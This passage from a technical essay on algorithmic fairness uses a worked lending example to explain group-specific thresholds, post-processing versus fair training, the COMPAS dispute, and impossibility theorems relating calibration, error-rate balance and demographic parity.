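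This is levelling down again, since about 24 people in A lose a loan and nobody in B gains one. Raising B to A's 91.3% would give another 35 people in B a loan but lower the value to 53.9.

Equalized odds is harder to meet. The best point available to both groups is B's original one, with a false positive rate of 28.6% and a true positive rate of 70.6%. It lies below A's curve, so the lender can reach it for A only by using the score less well than it could. One way is to approve all of A's top band, 16% of its middle band and 14% of its bottom band. The lender would then make a few loans that it expects to lose money on while refusing most of the people in a safer band. The value is 61.8.

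The lender also needs the score. With only the original yes-or-no decisions, it could not tell A's top band from the middle one. It would have to cancel 23% of A's approvals at random to reach equal opportunity, and the value would be 57.6 instead of 63.2.

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They assumed that lending is profitable when a person has at least an 82% chance of avoiding a serious default on any account. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

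Equalized odds was expensive because the scores predicted default most accurately for white people, and the lender cannot benefit from that extra accuracy under this criterion. It also made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would have repaid. But in the 200-applicant example, equalized odds costs about the same as demographic parity, so how the criteria rank by cost depends on the data.

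### Why each group gets its own threshold

*The cost of fairness in binary classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2018) derived the best rule for a given trade-off between accuracy and fairness. When the score is accurate and the lender may use group membership, the rule is a constant threshold for each group.

The shadow price shows where the thresholds come from. Under demographic parity, approving one more person in A widens the gap by a point, and approving one more person in B narrows it by a point. If a point costs λ, the lender should approve a person with repayment chance p when

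in A: 2p − 1 − λ > 0, so p > (1 + λ)/2

in B: 2p − 1 + λ > 0, so p > (1 − λ)/2

The lender's shadow price is 0.2, which gives thresholds of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A's middle band is exactly at the 0.6 threshold, so the tolerance determines how many of the band's members get a loan.

Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who repay, so the penalty for an approval is proportional to p. Approving someone in A raises A's true positive rate by p/0.69 points on average. At a shadow price of 0.23, the thresholds are 0.6 for A and about 0.41 for B.

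Hardt and his co-authors prove a broader result for any criterion based only on group, outcome and decision. If the score already contains all the information about repayment in the applicant's features, some rule that uses only score and group is at least as good as any other, including any rule that a model could learn by training under the constraint. For example, a lender with such a score could match a rule that also uses each applicant's job and address. For each applicant, the lender would draw a random person with the same score from the same group and copy the decision that the more complex rule would make about that person. The copied decisions would have the same error rates and the same value as the more complex rule's own decisions.

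Real scores are never perfectly accurate, but small errors increase the loss by only a limited amount. Hardt and colleagues compare the true and false positive rates of the actual and ideal scores for each group at every threshold. If no rate differs by more than one percentage point, the adjusted rule's expected loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 0.028 above the best possible.

Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues later gave a formula for the equal opportunity thresholds. Their procedure learns the score from records with known outcomes but sets the thresholds using records without known outcomes, which are often easier to get.

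### A finished model that cannot be repaired

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case in which correcting a finished model works very badly. In a version with specific numbers, half of all applicants repay. Group 1 makes up 90% of those who repay, and group 0 makes up 90% of those who default. A second feature, such as savings, predicts repayment slightly less well than group does, since 80% of repayers have savings and 80% of defaulters do not. Among people with the same outcome, savings are unrelated to group.

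A model trained only for accuracy approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. It is 90% accurate and ignores savings, because group is the better predictor whenever the two disagree. A later correction can use only the person's group and the model's decision, and here the decision adds no information beyond the group. The only way to equalise the error rates is therefore to approve the same share of each group at random, which is 50% accurate. A model trained under equalized odds would approve the people with savings, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, and would be 80% accurate.

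A good score would have prevented this. In group 1, people with savings have a 97% chance of repaying, and those without have a 69% chance. In group 0, the chances are 31% and 3%. Thresholds of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0 would approve exactly the people with savings.

Adjusting decisions after training can also fail when the model outputs a score. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues restrict the model to very few features. The trained model again uses group membership instead of savings, so everyone in a group has the same score and no threshold can separate them.

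The optimality proof assumes that the trained model outputs each person's chance of repaying, given all the available features. The first model violates this assumption because it outputs only yes or no, and the second because its restricted form leaves out useful information. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be part of training and propose training under an approximate constraint, then correcting the result on separate data. However, they also prove that learning the best fair yes-or-no classifier is computationally intractable in general.

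### Eleven thousand models

These counterexamples show what can go wrong but not how often. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) looked for such failures in real data. Hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on the 2016 method, but Cruz and Hardt argued that two errors had distorted many of the comparisons.

The first error was to compare methods at different tolerances. Researchers usually made the adjusted model satisfy equalized odds exactly, while the competing methods left a small gap. In an example from Cruz and Hardt (ICLR 2024), a model was 80.1% accurate with no constraint, 79.9% with a tolerance of 5 points and 77.6% with no gap allowed. A competing method with a 5-point gap and 79% accuracy would be more accurate than the strictly adjusted model but less accurate than the one adjusted to the same tolerance. To allow comparisons at equal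 tolerance, Cruz and Hardt wrote the adjustment as a linear program that accepts any tolerance.

The second error was comparing methods that started from different models. If a new fairness method uses a stronger underlying model than the one being adjusted, it can look better without reducing the gap any better. Cruz and Hardt dealt with this by "unprocessing", which means taking a model trained for fairness and choosing new group thresholds that maximise its accuracy with no fairness limit. This shows how good the model's scores are, and they can then adjust those same scores to any fairness tolerance.

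The experiments used five prediction tasks based on US census survey data, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. The tasks were to predict income, employment, commuting time, public health insurance coverage and whether a person had moved. The experiments covered each task twice, once with four racial groups and once with two. A smaller dataset on medical spending, with about 49,000 records and three groups, brought the total to 11 test scenarios.

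In each scenario they trained 1,000 models. They used four standard model types, alone and combined with up to five fairness methods, including two versions of the reductions approach. This gave 20 combinations, and they trained each with 50 different settings. They then unprocessed every model, picked the most accurate one on validation data, and adjusted it to a range of tolerances in steps of one point.

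In all 11 scenarios, the adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within the margin of error. Solving the linear program for the adjustment usually took a few seconds, while the main reductions method took at least ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

Fairness methods can still be useful in training. With four racial groups, one of these methods produced the most accurate model on three of the five census tasks. Cruz and Hardt suggest that its extra computing time may have helped it find better scores. They advise taking the model with the best scores, however it was trained, and imposing the fairness limit afterwards.

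Some scenarios also left little for any method to improve, because with two groups the most accurate models for employment and moving house already had gaps below one point. Results on the medical data had wide margins of error. Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, not images or text, and standard methods probably produce scores close to the best possible on such data. On face photographs, Troxell and his co-authors found that their fairness layer beat a correction applied after training, although they limited differences in average scores, not error rates.

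Cruz and Hardt's findings are harder to reconcile with those of Agarwal and colleagues, whose reductions method matched or beat adjustment after training on four smaller tabular datasets. Cruz and Hardt tested that method with many settings and compared it at equal tolerances, so their study is stronger evidence for large tabular datasets.

### Eight domains and a widely used tool

Cruz and Hardt chose their thresholds on validation data and had very large samples, but practitioners often have neither. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested the adjustment tool in Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, choosing thresholds on the training data as the toolkit's own examples do. The study covers eight domains, including criminal justice, two kinds of lending, healthcare and education. Two use the same law school records, so there are seven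 independent data sources.

Narla applied demographic parity to 21 combinations of model and domain. The adjustment narrowed the gap in nine of the 14 combinations where it was originally above 20 points, and widened it in three of the four where it was originally below 5 points.

The five failures with large gaps mostly result from how Narla measured the gap and chose the thresholds. With several groups, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates, so one very small group can determine it. The test data for COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Dropping groups with fewer than 30 test records reversed four of the failures.

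| Data and model | Gap before and after, as first measured | Gap before and after, with the problem fixed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 | Small groups dropped |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | 20.2 → 16.3 | Small groups dropped |
| Census income, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | 30.1 → 11.4 | Small groups dropped |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 | Small groups dropped |
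| Student grades, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.5 → 0.7 | Thresholds chosen on held-out data |

The fifth failure is the kind the theory predicts when scores are inaccurate. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores look far more certain for those people than for new applicants, and thresholds chosen using the training scores do not work for new applicants. Dropping small groups fixes only the measurement. People in those groups still receive decisions, and the sample is too small to show whether the adjustment is fair to them.

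There is little evidence on small gaps. The three increases were from 1.8 to 1.9 points, from 0.5 to 1.6 and from 0.9 to 3.1. A lender with a 5-point tolerance would have had no reason to adjust these models, because their gaps were within it before the adjustment as well as after.

Equal prediction rates across groups are not enough, as one of the lending results shows. A model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as for the highest. After the adjustment, the rates were almost equal, but only because the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4%. The real default rate was 20%. Narla notes that the tool had also switched to a different accuracy target, so the fairness constraint was not the only cause.

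### Closed language models

Companies can also use a language model as a classifier by describing a case and asking for a prediction. If the model is closed, they cannot retrain it or see its internal workings, so the obvious option is to adjust its predictions. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* tests this approach with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and three open models.

The researchers ask the language model how likely the outcome is for each person and how likely that person is to belong to each group. They correct these probabilities against a set of known cases and train a small fair classifier on the result, leaving the language model unchanged. For the Adult income data, they reduce each person to four numbers, one for each combination of sex and income level.

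The method gave good trade-offs between accuracy and fairness on five datasets. The researchers also varied the amount of data on Adult, using open models, and found that the method worked best with fewer than about 1,000 labelled examples. With more data, its results levelled off, and classifiers trained on the original features or on the model's internal representations did better. This is a mild version of the problem Woodworth and colleagues described, since four numbers cannot hold everything useful about a person. Leaving out the questions about group usually made the results worse, but not on COMPAS, because the language models were poor at guessing race from the records.

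### Group membership, unequal thresholds and coin tosses

A lender can apply a separate threshold to each group only if it knows each applicant's group. Many organisations do not collect this information, and using it may be illegal. Menon and Williamson give the best rule for this case as well. The lender estimates each person's chance of belonging to A and raises the threshold as that chance rises. With equal-sized groups and a penalty of 0.2 per point, the threshold would be 0.4 for someone certain to be in B, 0.5 for someone equally likely to be in either group, and 0.6 for someone certain to be in A. Yang and colleagues extend these individual corrections to several sensitive features at once.

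This solves the practical problem, but a lender that infers race from other data may not seem any better than one that asks for it. It also works only if the features help predict group membership. If the lender sees only the score band, it has to treat everyone in a band alike, and the best way to close the demographic parity gap completely is to approve everybody, for a value of 40. With group membership, it could close the gap and get 62. Ignoring group membership can therefore greatly reduce the value a lender can achieve while treating groups fairly.

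Even when the lender knows everyone's group, the adjustment treats equally risky people differently. Under equal opportunity, an applicant in B with a 0.6 probability of repaying is certain to get a loan, while an applicant in A with the same probability gets one only one time in five. Group thresholds can also affect people other than those being decided on, as in the bail decisions studied in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), where public safety is at stake.

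Training under a constraint has the same problem, since the reductions method also refused loans to some of A's middle band while approving all of B's. Adjustment makes the difference easy to see, because anyone can read the two thresholds. The objection is to the fairness criterion, whether the lender applies it during training or afterward.

Hardt and his co-authors also question whether two people with the same score are always alike in the relevant way. They construct two cases in which the scores, groups and outcomes have exactly the same statistics. In the first, the score combines a person's financial record with a proxy for group membership, such as the language spoken at home, and the adjustment removes the proxy. In the second, the score measures wealth, which directly determines repayment, and the adjustment favours the poorer group to compensate. Most people would judge the two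 cases differently, but nobody can tell from the statistics alone whether different thresholds correct an unfair score or override a fair one.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) defend the adjustment partly by the incentives it gives lenders. When a score predicts poorly for a small group, a lender that only wants profit may reject applicants from that group who would repay, and it has little reason to improve the score. Under equal opportunity, poor predictions reduce the lender's own profit, and it can reduce that loss by collecting better data. The argument is plausible for a lender that can afford better data, but their credit score study does not test whether lenders respond this way.

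A further objection to randomisation is that two identical applicants from the same group may get different answers. Narla found that identical runs of the Fairlearn tool gave different results until the random draws were fixed in advance. Fixing them makes a decision repeatable, but the applicant's result still depends on a draw unrelated to their case.

How much randomness the lender needs depends on the criterion and the score. Equal opportunity needs none if the score is fine-grained enough, because the lender can meet the required rate with one exact threshold per group. The lottery in A's middle band exists only because 30 people share the same score. Equalized odds usually needs randomisation if the gap must be zero, but allowing a small gap can remove that need. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, allowing a gap of 5 points was enough for every group to have a fixed rule.

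A lottery among people with equal scores is also easier to defend than one that passes over a stronger applicant for a weaker one. The equal opportunity rule for the 200 applicants needs only the first kind of lottery, but the equalized odds rule needs the second, so a lender has good reason to prefer a small tolerance over exact equality.

### Accuracy first, fairness after

When a lender adjusts a finished model to limit the gap between groups, fairness takes priority over accuracy if the limit binds, meaning that the best rule without the limit would break it. This holds even though the lender builds the most accurate model it can before considering the gap, an order that can make fairness look like an afterthought.

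The original rule has an equal opportunity gap of 20.7 points. The results after adjustment are:

| Tolerance | Gap after adjustment | Value | Does the limit bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 20.7 points | 68 | No |
| 10 points | 10 points | 65.5 | Yes |
| 0 points | 0 points | 63.2 | Yes |

With a tolerance of 25 points, the lender keeps its original rule. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) proves for demographic parity in general that if the most accurate rule already meets the tolerance, it is also the best fair rule. The lender then gives up nothing for fairness, so its choice does not show which goal it ranks higher. With a tolerance of 10 points or zero, the lender has to give up as much value as it takes to meet the limit. Fairness then outranks accuracy up to the limit, just as it would if the lender had imposed the same limit during training.

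If accuracy had strict priority, fairness could only decide between equally accurate rules. No other rule in the example matches the original's value of 68, so the gap would stay at 20.7 points. Accuracy would also rank above fairness if the lender set a minimum value, as in the reversed problem of Zafar and his co-authors. With a minimum of 66, the adjustment would have to stop at a gap of 12 points. If the lender instead adjusts the decisions with a weighted penalty, as Ţifrea and colleagues do, the weight determines whether accuracy or fairness ranks higher.

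The order of the steps can still affect how much accuracy is lost by requiring fairness. In the example with savings, correcting the finished model satisfies equalized odds at 50% accuracy, while training under the constraint satisfies it at 80%. Both approaches put fairness first, but a manager who saw only the 50% figure might decide that fairness reduces accuracy too much and loosen the constraint.

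## Fairness criteria that cannot all be required at once

A designer cannot avoid choosing between fairness criteria by requiring all of them, because they cannot all hold at once. Matsui Smola and Smola recount that researchers working on educational and employment tests found this in the 1960s and 1970s, when they compared competing definitions of a fair test. The problem became widely known in 2016, through a dispute over a risk score used in American courts.

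### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by Northpointe, estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Judges use it in decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. In the table, a "flag" is any rating above low risk.

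| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a flag | 63% | 59% |

The first row is the false positive rate, with reoffending as the positive outcome. ProPublica, the news organisation that published the analysis, concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The company Northpointe rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on figures like those in the last row, which show predictive parity, meaning that flagged defendants reoffended at roughly the same rate in both groups. Other researchers added that the score was calibrated. ProPublica answered that a tool can serve judges well and still look very different to the defendants it wrongly classes as future criminals.

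*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset, which raised the reoffending rate to 45.1% from the correct 36.2%. The error distorts the last row of the table but barely affects the first two, because each of those rows includes only people with the same outcome. The central disagreement remains after the error is corrected.

### Chouldechova's identity

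Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* why no score could have satisfied both sides. Her argument uses only some counting and applies equally well to loans.

Take a group in which a share p would repay, and let v be the share of approved people who repay. For every approved repayer there are (1 − v)/v approved defaulters. Approved repayers make up p × TPR of the group, where TPR is the true positive rate, so approved defaulters make up p × TPR × (1 − v)/v. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who would default, gives the false positive rate:

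FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × TPR

The lender's original rule fits:

A: 0.69/0.31 × 0.2125/0.7875 × 0.913 = 54.8%

B: 0.51/0.49 × 0.28/0.72 × 0.706 = 28.6%

If the lender equalised v and the true positive rate, only the first factor would differ between the groups. It is 2.23 for A and 1.04 for B, so A's false positive rate would have to be 2.1 times B's. The two rates could be equal only if the lender approved only people who are certain to repay, which would make both rates zero, but none of the lender's three bands contains such people.

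In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9. The identity therefore shows that equal predictive values made some imbalance unavoidable, but not that the imbalance had to be this large. Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance at other cutoffs, including the higher one that some critics of ProPublica preferred.

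### The theorem about scores

The identity applies to decisions at a single cutoff. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for the scores themselves. A score can be calibrated within groups and also balanced for both the positive and negative classes only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Balance for the positive class means that people with the good outcome have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for people with the bad outcome.

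The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who default and y the average score of people who repay. In a group with base rate p, the average score is (1 − p)x + py. Calibration makes this average equal to p, because people with score s repay at rate s, so the scores add up to the number of repayers. Therefore

(1 − p)x + py = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. If y is 1, then x is 0 and the score is perfect. Otherwise, x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so the base rate p must be too.

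The lender's calibrated score fails both balance conditions. Repayers average 0.77 in A and 0.62 in B, and defaulters average 0.51 and 0.40. The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to a loan officer who writes down probabilities by hand. When base rates are equal, a calibrated score can satisfy both balance conditions, for example if everyone receives the same score, but it is not guaranteed to.

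### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Most fairness criteria based on approval rates, error rates or calibration belong to one of three families. Independence requires the score to have the same distribution in both groups, which gives demographic parity at every threshold. Separation requires the score to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, which gives equalized odds at every threshold. Sufficiency requires people with the same score to have the same chance of the good outcome in both groups. Calibration within groups also requires that chance to equal the score.

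Each family is attainable alone. When base rates differ, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that every pair conflicts:

| Required together | What remains |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Only scores that carry no information about the outcome |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only perfect scores |
| Independence and sufficiency | Nothing |

The last row holds because sufficiency requires the chances attached to the scores to average out to each group's base rate, while independence makes those averages equal. Both can't be true when the base rates differ. The middle row strengthens the argument about x and y above.

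For the first row, consider decisions with the same true and false positive rates in both groups. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, so the two approval rates differ by

(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

The lender's best rule under equalized odds approved 70.6% of repayers and 28.6% of defaulters. The formula gives an approval gap of 18 × 0.42, or 7.6 points, which matches the 57.6 people the rule approves in A and the 50 in B. Under equalized odds, this gap disappears only if TPR equals FPR, so that repayers and defaulters have the same chance of a loan.

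In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) give a mortgage example in which a third of 6,000 experienced workers pay on time, compared with a tenth of 2,000 young workers. A bank that selects 30% of each group satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds if its true and false positive rates are also 30% in each group. But only 60 of the 600 young applicants it selects will pay on time, no better than if it had chosen them at random. The researchers note that many legal and professional frameworks adopt statistical parity because it needs no data on outcomes. They recommend examining base rates before relying on statistical parity.

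### What is left for the lender

Satisfying one fairness criterion can reverse or widen the gap on another. The original rule has an equal opportunity gap of 20.7 points in A's favour. Under exact demographic parity, the lender approves 50 people in each group, including 45 of A's 69 repayers and 36 of B's 51. The true positive rates are now 65.2% for A and 70.6% for B, a gap of 5.4 points in B's favour. The predictive parity gap grows from 6.75 points to 18, because everyone approved in A comes from the top band.

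Requiring several criteria exactly shrinks the feasible set further:

| Required exactly | Best rule | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approve 50 in each group | 62 |
| Equalized odds | Approve 57.6 in A and 50 in B | 61.8 |
| Demographic parity and equal opportunity | Approve 69 in each group | 58.2 |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Approve everybody | 40 |
| Equalized odds and predictive parity | Approve nobody | 0 |

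The third row shows that some pairs of criteria are compatible. The lender can satisfy both equal opportunity and demographic parity by approving 19 people from A's middle band, 19 from B's bottom band, and everyone in the bands above those. The last two rows illustrate the impossibility results. In the fourth, the lender can use only rules that ignore the score. In the fifth, the only rule left is to make no loans, so there are no approved applicants to compare for predictive parity.

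Allowing some tolerance can make it possible to meet all the criteria at once. With a limit of 10 points on each gap, the rule that approves 60 people in A and 50 in B, worth 64, meets demographic parity and equalized odds but misses predictive parity, with a gap of 13 points. A rule worth 60.4 meets all three. It approves the same numbers, but takes only 44 of the 50 people in A's top band and fills the other 16 places from the middle band. It meets the limits by turning away six of A's safest borrowers in favour of riskier ones.

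A weighted objective, by contrast, always returns a rule. Suppose the lender subtracts 0.2 from a rule's score for each point of gap in true positive rates, false positive rates and predictive parity. The original rule then scores 57.3, and the rule with 60 and 50 approvals scores 60.6. The second rule is an improvement, but the scores don't show that no weight, however large, would close all three gaps while the lender still made any loans.

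Hard constraints can expose a conflict between fairness criteria. If no rule satisfies all the constraints, a linear program solver reports that no solution exists, and in neural network training the multipliers keep growing. The same can happen when fairness limits are combined with safety limits. But there is no warning when a useless rule technically satisfies the constraints, as in the fourth row of the table. A lender who saw only the word "feasible" could then miss the conflict as easily as one who saw only a weighted score.

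### How much room tolerances leave in practice

Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score nearly meets all three conditions, then either prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates must be nearly equal, and how nearly depends on how far the score is allowed to deviate from the conditions.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, examined how much room small tolerances leave. They first looked at false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. If each may differ between groups by γ and the base rates differ by Δ, the limits are compatible when a group's two error rates are within 2γ/Δ of each other. As a share of all possible pairs of error rates, that is

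4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ²

For the lender's base rates, a tolerance of 5 points leaves 80% of all pairs and a tolerance of 1 point leaves 21%. These figures overstate the usable options, because half of those pairs belong to classifiers that do worse than chance and the count may include pairs that no available data could produce.

The experiments used five real datasets and 16 prediction tasks, this time with predictive parity in place of accuracy. For each task, the researchers asked whether some selection of people would meet all three limits without making the selection less precise. The list had to contain 30% errors, to imitate an imperfect model. Some of the results:

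| Task and groups | Base rates | Share of people selected for which a solution exists |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default in Taiwan, by sex | 21% and 24% | Any |
| Mathematics exam in Ukraine, urban and rural | 28% and 40% | 5% to 90% |
| Commuting time in New York, by race | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Ukrainian-language exam, by sex | 4% and 11% | None |
| Diabetes risk in Bangladesh, by sex | 45% and 90% | 5% to 10% |

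The exam has no solution even though its base rates differ by 6 points, while the commuting task has many solutions with a difference of 21 points. Chouldechova's identity explains part of this because it depends on the odds, p/(1 − p). The higher odds are 2.7 times the lower in the exam and 2.4 times the lower in the commuting task.

These results are encouraging evidence that solutions exist, but a lender may not be able to find them. The search used the true outcomes to pick exactly the right mix of successes and errors from each group, whereas a model has to make its predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. The paper also notes that splitting people by two attributes at once, such as race and sex, generally widens the differences in base rates and leaves fewer solutions.

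Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, build on this work to argue that developers should keep conflicting metrics and optimise them jointly, within stated tolerances. They argue that dropping a metric silences the people whose idea of fairness it expresses. They also expect conflicting objectives to stop a model from exploiting the quirks of any single metric. This second argument is less well supported, because one of its main examples is a model that learned to label images and estimate depth together, and those tasks do not contradict each other the way fairness criteria do.

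Even a single criterion can make predictions worse if one group is harder to predict, as *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves for any non-negative cost. The lender's most accurate rule makes 23 mistakes in A and 29 in B. No rule based on the score can get B below 29, so equal accuracy would require six extra mistakes in A. Than shows that limited data and overly simple models can also produce disparities, but the limited-data result is for the worst case and does not predict the size of the disparity on an ordinary dataset.

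### No finite checklist is enough

The classical theorems rule out particular combinations of fairness criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that a model can pass every test on a compatible list and still be unfair.

Suppose a lender's checklist compares two groups' average scores and the share of each group scoring above 0.5. In one group, half the people score 0.4 and half score 0.8. In the other, half score 0.3 and half score 0.9. Both groups average 0.6, and half of each group scores above 0.5, so the checklist shows no difference. But if the lender raises its approval threshold to 0.85, it approves half of the second group and nobody in the first.

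The general proof represents each group's data as a point in an infinite-dimensional space, and the difference between the two groups as an arrow between their points. Each criterion corresponds to one direction in that space and holds when the arrow has no component in that direction. Finitely many criteria cover only finitely many directions, so the arrow can be perpendicular to all of them and still have nonzero length. A new criterion in the arrow's own direction is then violated, even if base rates are equal.

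The researchers used three datasets to measure how much difference between the groups remains after the best possible criteria are applied. On COMPAS, the remaining difference was too small to measure after only two criteria. The theorem also counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, including differences that nobody would object to. It is a good reason not to call a model fair just because it passed ten tests, but it gives little reason to think that another test would find something wrong.

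The same authors extend the conflict between independence and separation to tolerances. For yes-or-no decisions, TPR − FPR can be at most

(approval gap + larger error-rate gap) / (difference in base rates)

The lender's equalized odds rule is exactly at this limit, 7.6/18 = 0.42. In tests, requiring exactly equal error rates reduced how well the decisions separated good from bad outcomes only in the group that was easier to predict. Equalized odds had the same effect in the lender's case.

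### An accounting identity

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure how much unfairness has to remain when the criteria cannot all hold. They assume a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome they prove that

weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × (A's share of repayers − A's share of defaulters)

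Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' repayment rates at the same score. The weights are larger where there are many people and both groups are well represented.

In the lending example, the mean squared error is 0.177. A has 57.5% of the repayers and 38.75% of the defaulters, so the right side is 0.177 × 0.1875 = 0.033. On the left side, the imbalance among repayers contributes 0.022, the imbalance among defaulters contributes 0.011, and miscalibration contributes nothing. If the scores were balanced and had the same mean squared error, miscalibration would have to contribute the whole 0.033.

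The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is the case where the left side of the identity is zero. The identity also implies that an adjustment that doesn't change accuracy can only move unfairness from one criterion to another, while one that reduces accuracy increases total unfairness. Elzayn and Goldin observed both effects on COMPAS. As they raised the weight on imbalance among people with the positive outcome, that imbalance fell, but miscalibration and total unfairness rose, which a designer tracking only the penalised imbalance would have missed.

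However, the total is a net figure, so unfairness to A in one place can cancel unfairness to B in another, and a small total does not ensure that either group fares well. The total does not include demographic parity.

The conflict can also disappear when the outcome is a quantity. In one example, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score is 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, with its members distributed at random within each half. The score is imperfect and the groups' average outcomes differ, yet it is calibrated and balanced for both groups. Predicting what fraction of a loan a borrower will repay might therefore leave more room to satisfy both criteria than predicting whether they will default, though real data would rarely fit this pattern so neatly.

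### When people respond to the rule

All these results take base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let people decide how to behave once they know the rule. Complying, for instance by paying taxes honestly, has a private cost c, and a favourable decision is worth r. Compliance raises a person's chance of that decision from FPR to TPR, so they comply when

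c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

The base rate is the share of the group whose costs are below that level. An institution can therefore change this rate by changing r, which Penn and Patty call the stakes.

In their solution, the institution first equalises true and false positive rates by randomly adjusting decisions, as Hardt and colleagues did. It then sets the stakes for each group so that the same share of each group complies. Predictive parity follows because the groups then have equal base rates and equal error rates.

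The drawback is that the same decision now has different consequences for different groups. Suppose every cost in one group is one unit higher than in the other. If TPR − FPR is 0.42, as under the lender's equalized odds rule, a favourable decision must be worth 2.4 units more to members of the high-cost group, which might mean offering them cheaper loans. Equal stakes can work only if neither group has higher costs throughout, and even then the institution may have to discourage compliance to make the groups equal.

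The model suits behaviour that people can still change, such as following regulations, but not a medical diagnosis or a past conviction. It requires the institution to know the distribution of costs in each group. Penn and Patty present their mechanism as proof of what is possible, not as a recommendation.

### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of these conflicts are not between actual requirements of fairness. He imagines people split between two rooms. Each person holds a coin labeled with its exact chance of landing heads, which varies from coin to coin. An algorithm reports the chance on each label as the score and predicts heads if it is above one half.

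Here is a version with 100 people in each room:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 60 coins at 0.8, 40 at 0.05 | 50 coins at 0.6, 50 at 0.4 |
| Expected share of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 96% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 80% | 60% |

The argument has three steps:

1. The algorithm is fair to everyone. It uses the best possible evidence about each coin and takes no account of the room.
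2. It violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity.
3. A fair algorithm cannot violate a genuine requirement of fairness, so none of these criteria is one.

Base rates are equal in the two rooms, so different base rates cannot explain the violations. Calibration within groups still holds, because coins labelled 0.8 land heads 80% of the time in any room. If Hedden is right, the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not create a dilemma about fairness, since only one of its three conditions could be a requirement of fairness. He allows that violating the other two may be evidence of unfairness, and that people can use a fair prediction unfairly.

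One objection is that people do not come labeled with a score. A lender's score of 0.6 depends on its records, and unequal error rates can indicate that those records describe one group poorly. Hedden can accept this objection, because it gives a reason to investigate unequal error rates without showing that fairness requires equal ones.

The rooms are also hard to treat as a model of race or sex, because nobody's coin is worse as a result of how others have treated people in that room. Hedden replies that if the coins were unjustly distributed, the wrong would be society's and not the algorithm's. That seems correct about the prediction, but a lender also decides who gets a loan, whereas nobody in the coin case gains or loses anything. Someone can therefore agree with Hedden about predictions and still support demographic parity as a rule for allocating loans.

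Calibration within groups, the criterion that survives Hedden's argument, offers little protection by itself, and Hedden does not claim that it is sufficient. A lender could discard its score bands and give everyone in A a score of 0.69 and everyone in B a score of 0.51. Both scores would be calibrated within groups, but with a threshold of 0.6, the lender would approve all of A and none of B. Hedden's argument is most damaging to exact equality as a universal hard constraint. A particular institution could still adopt limits or weights for its own reasons.

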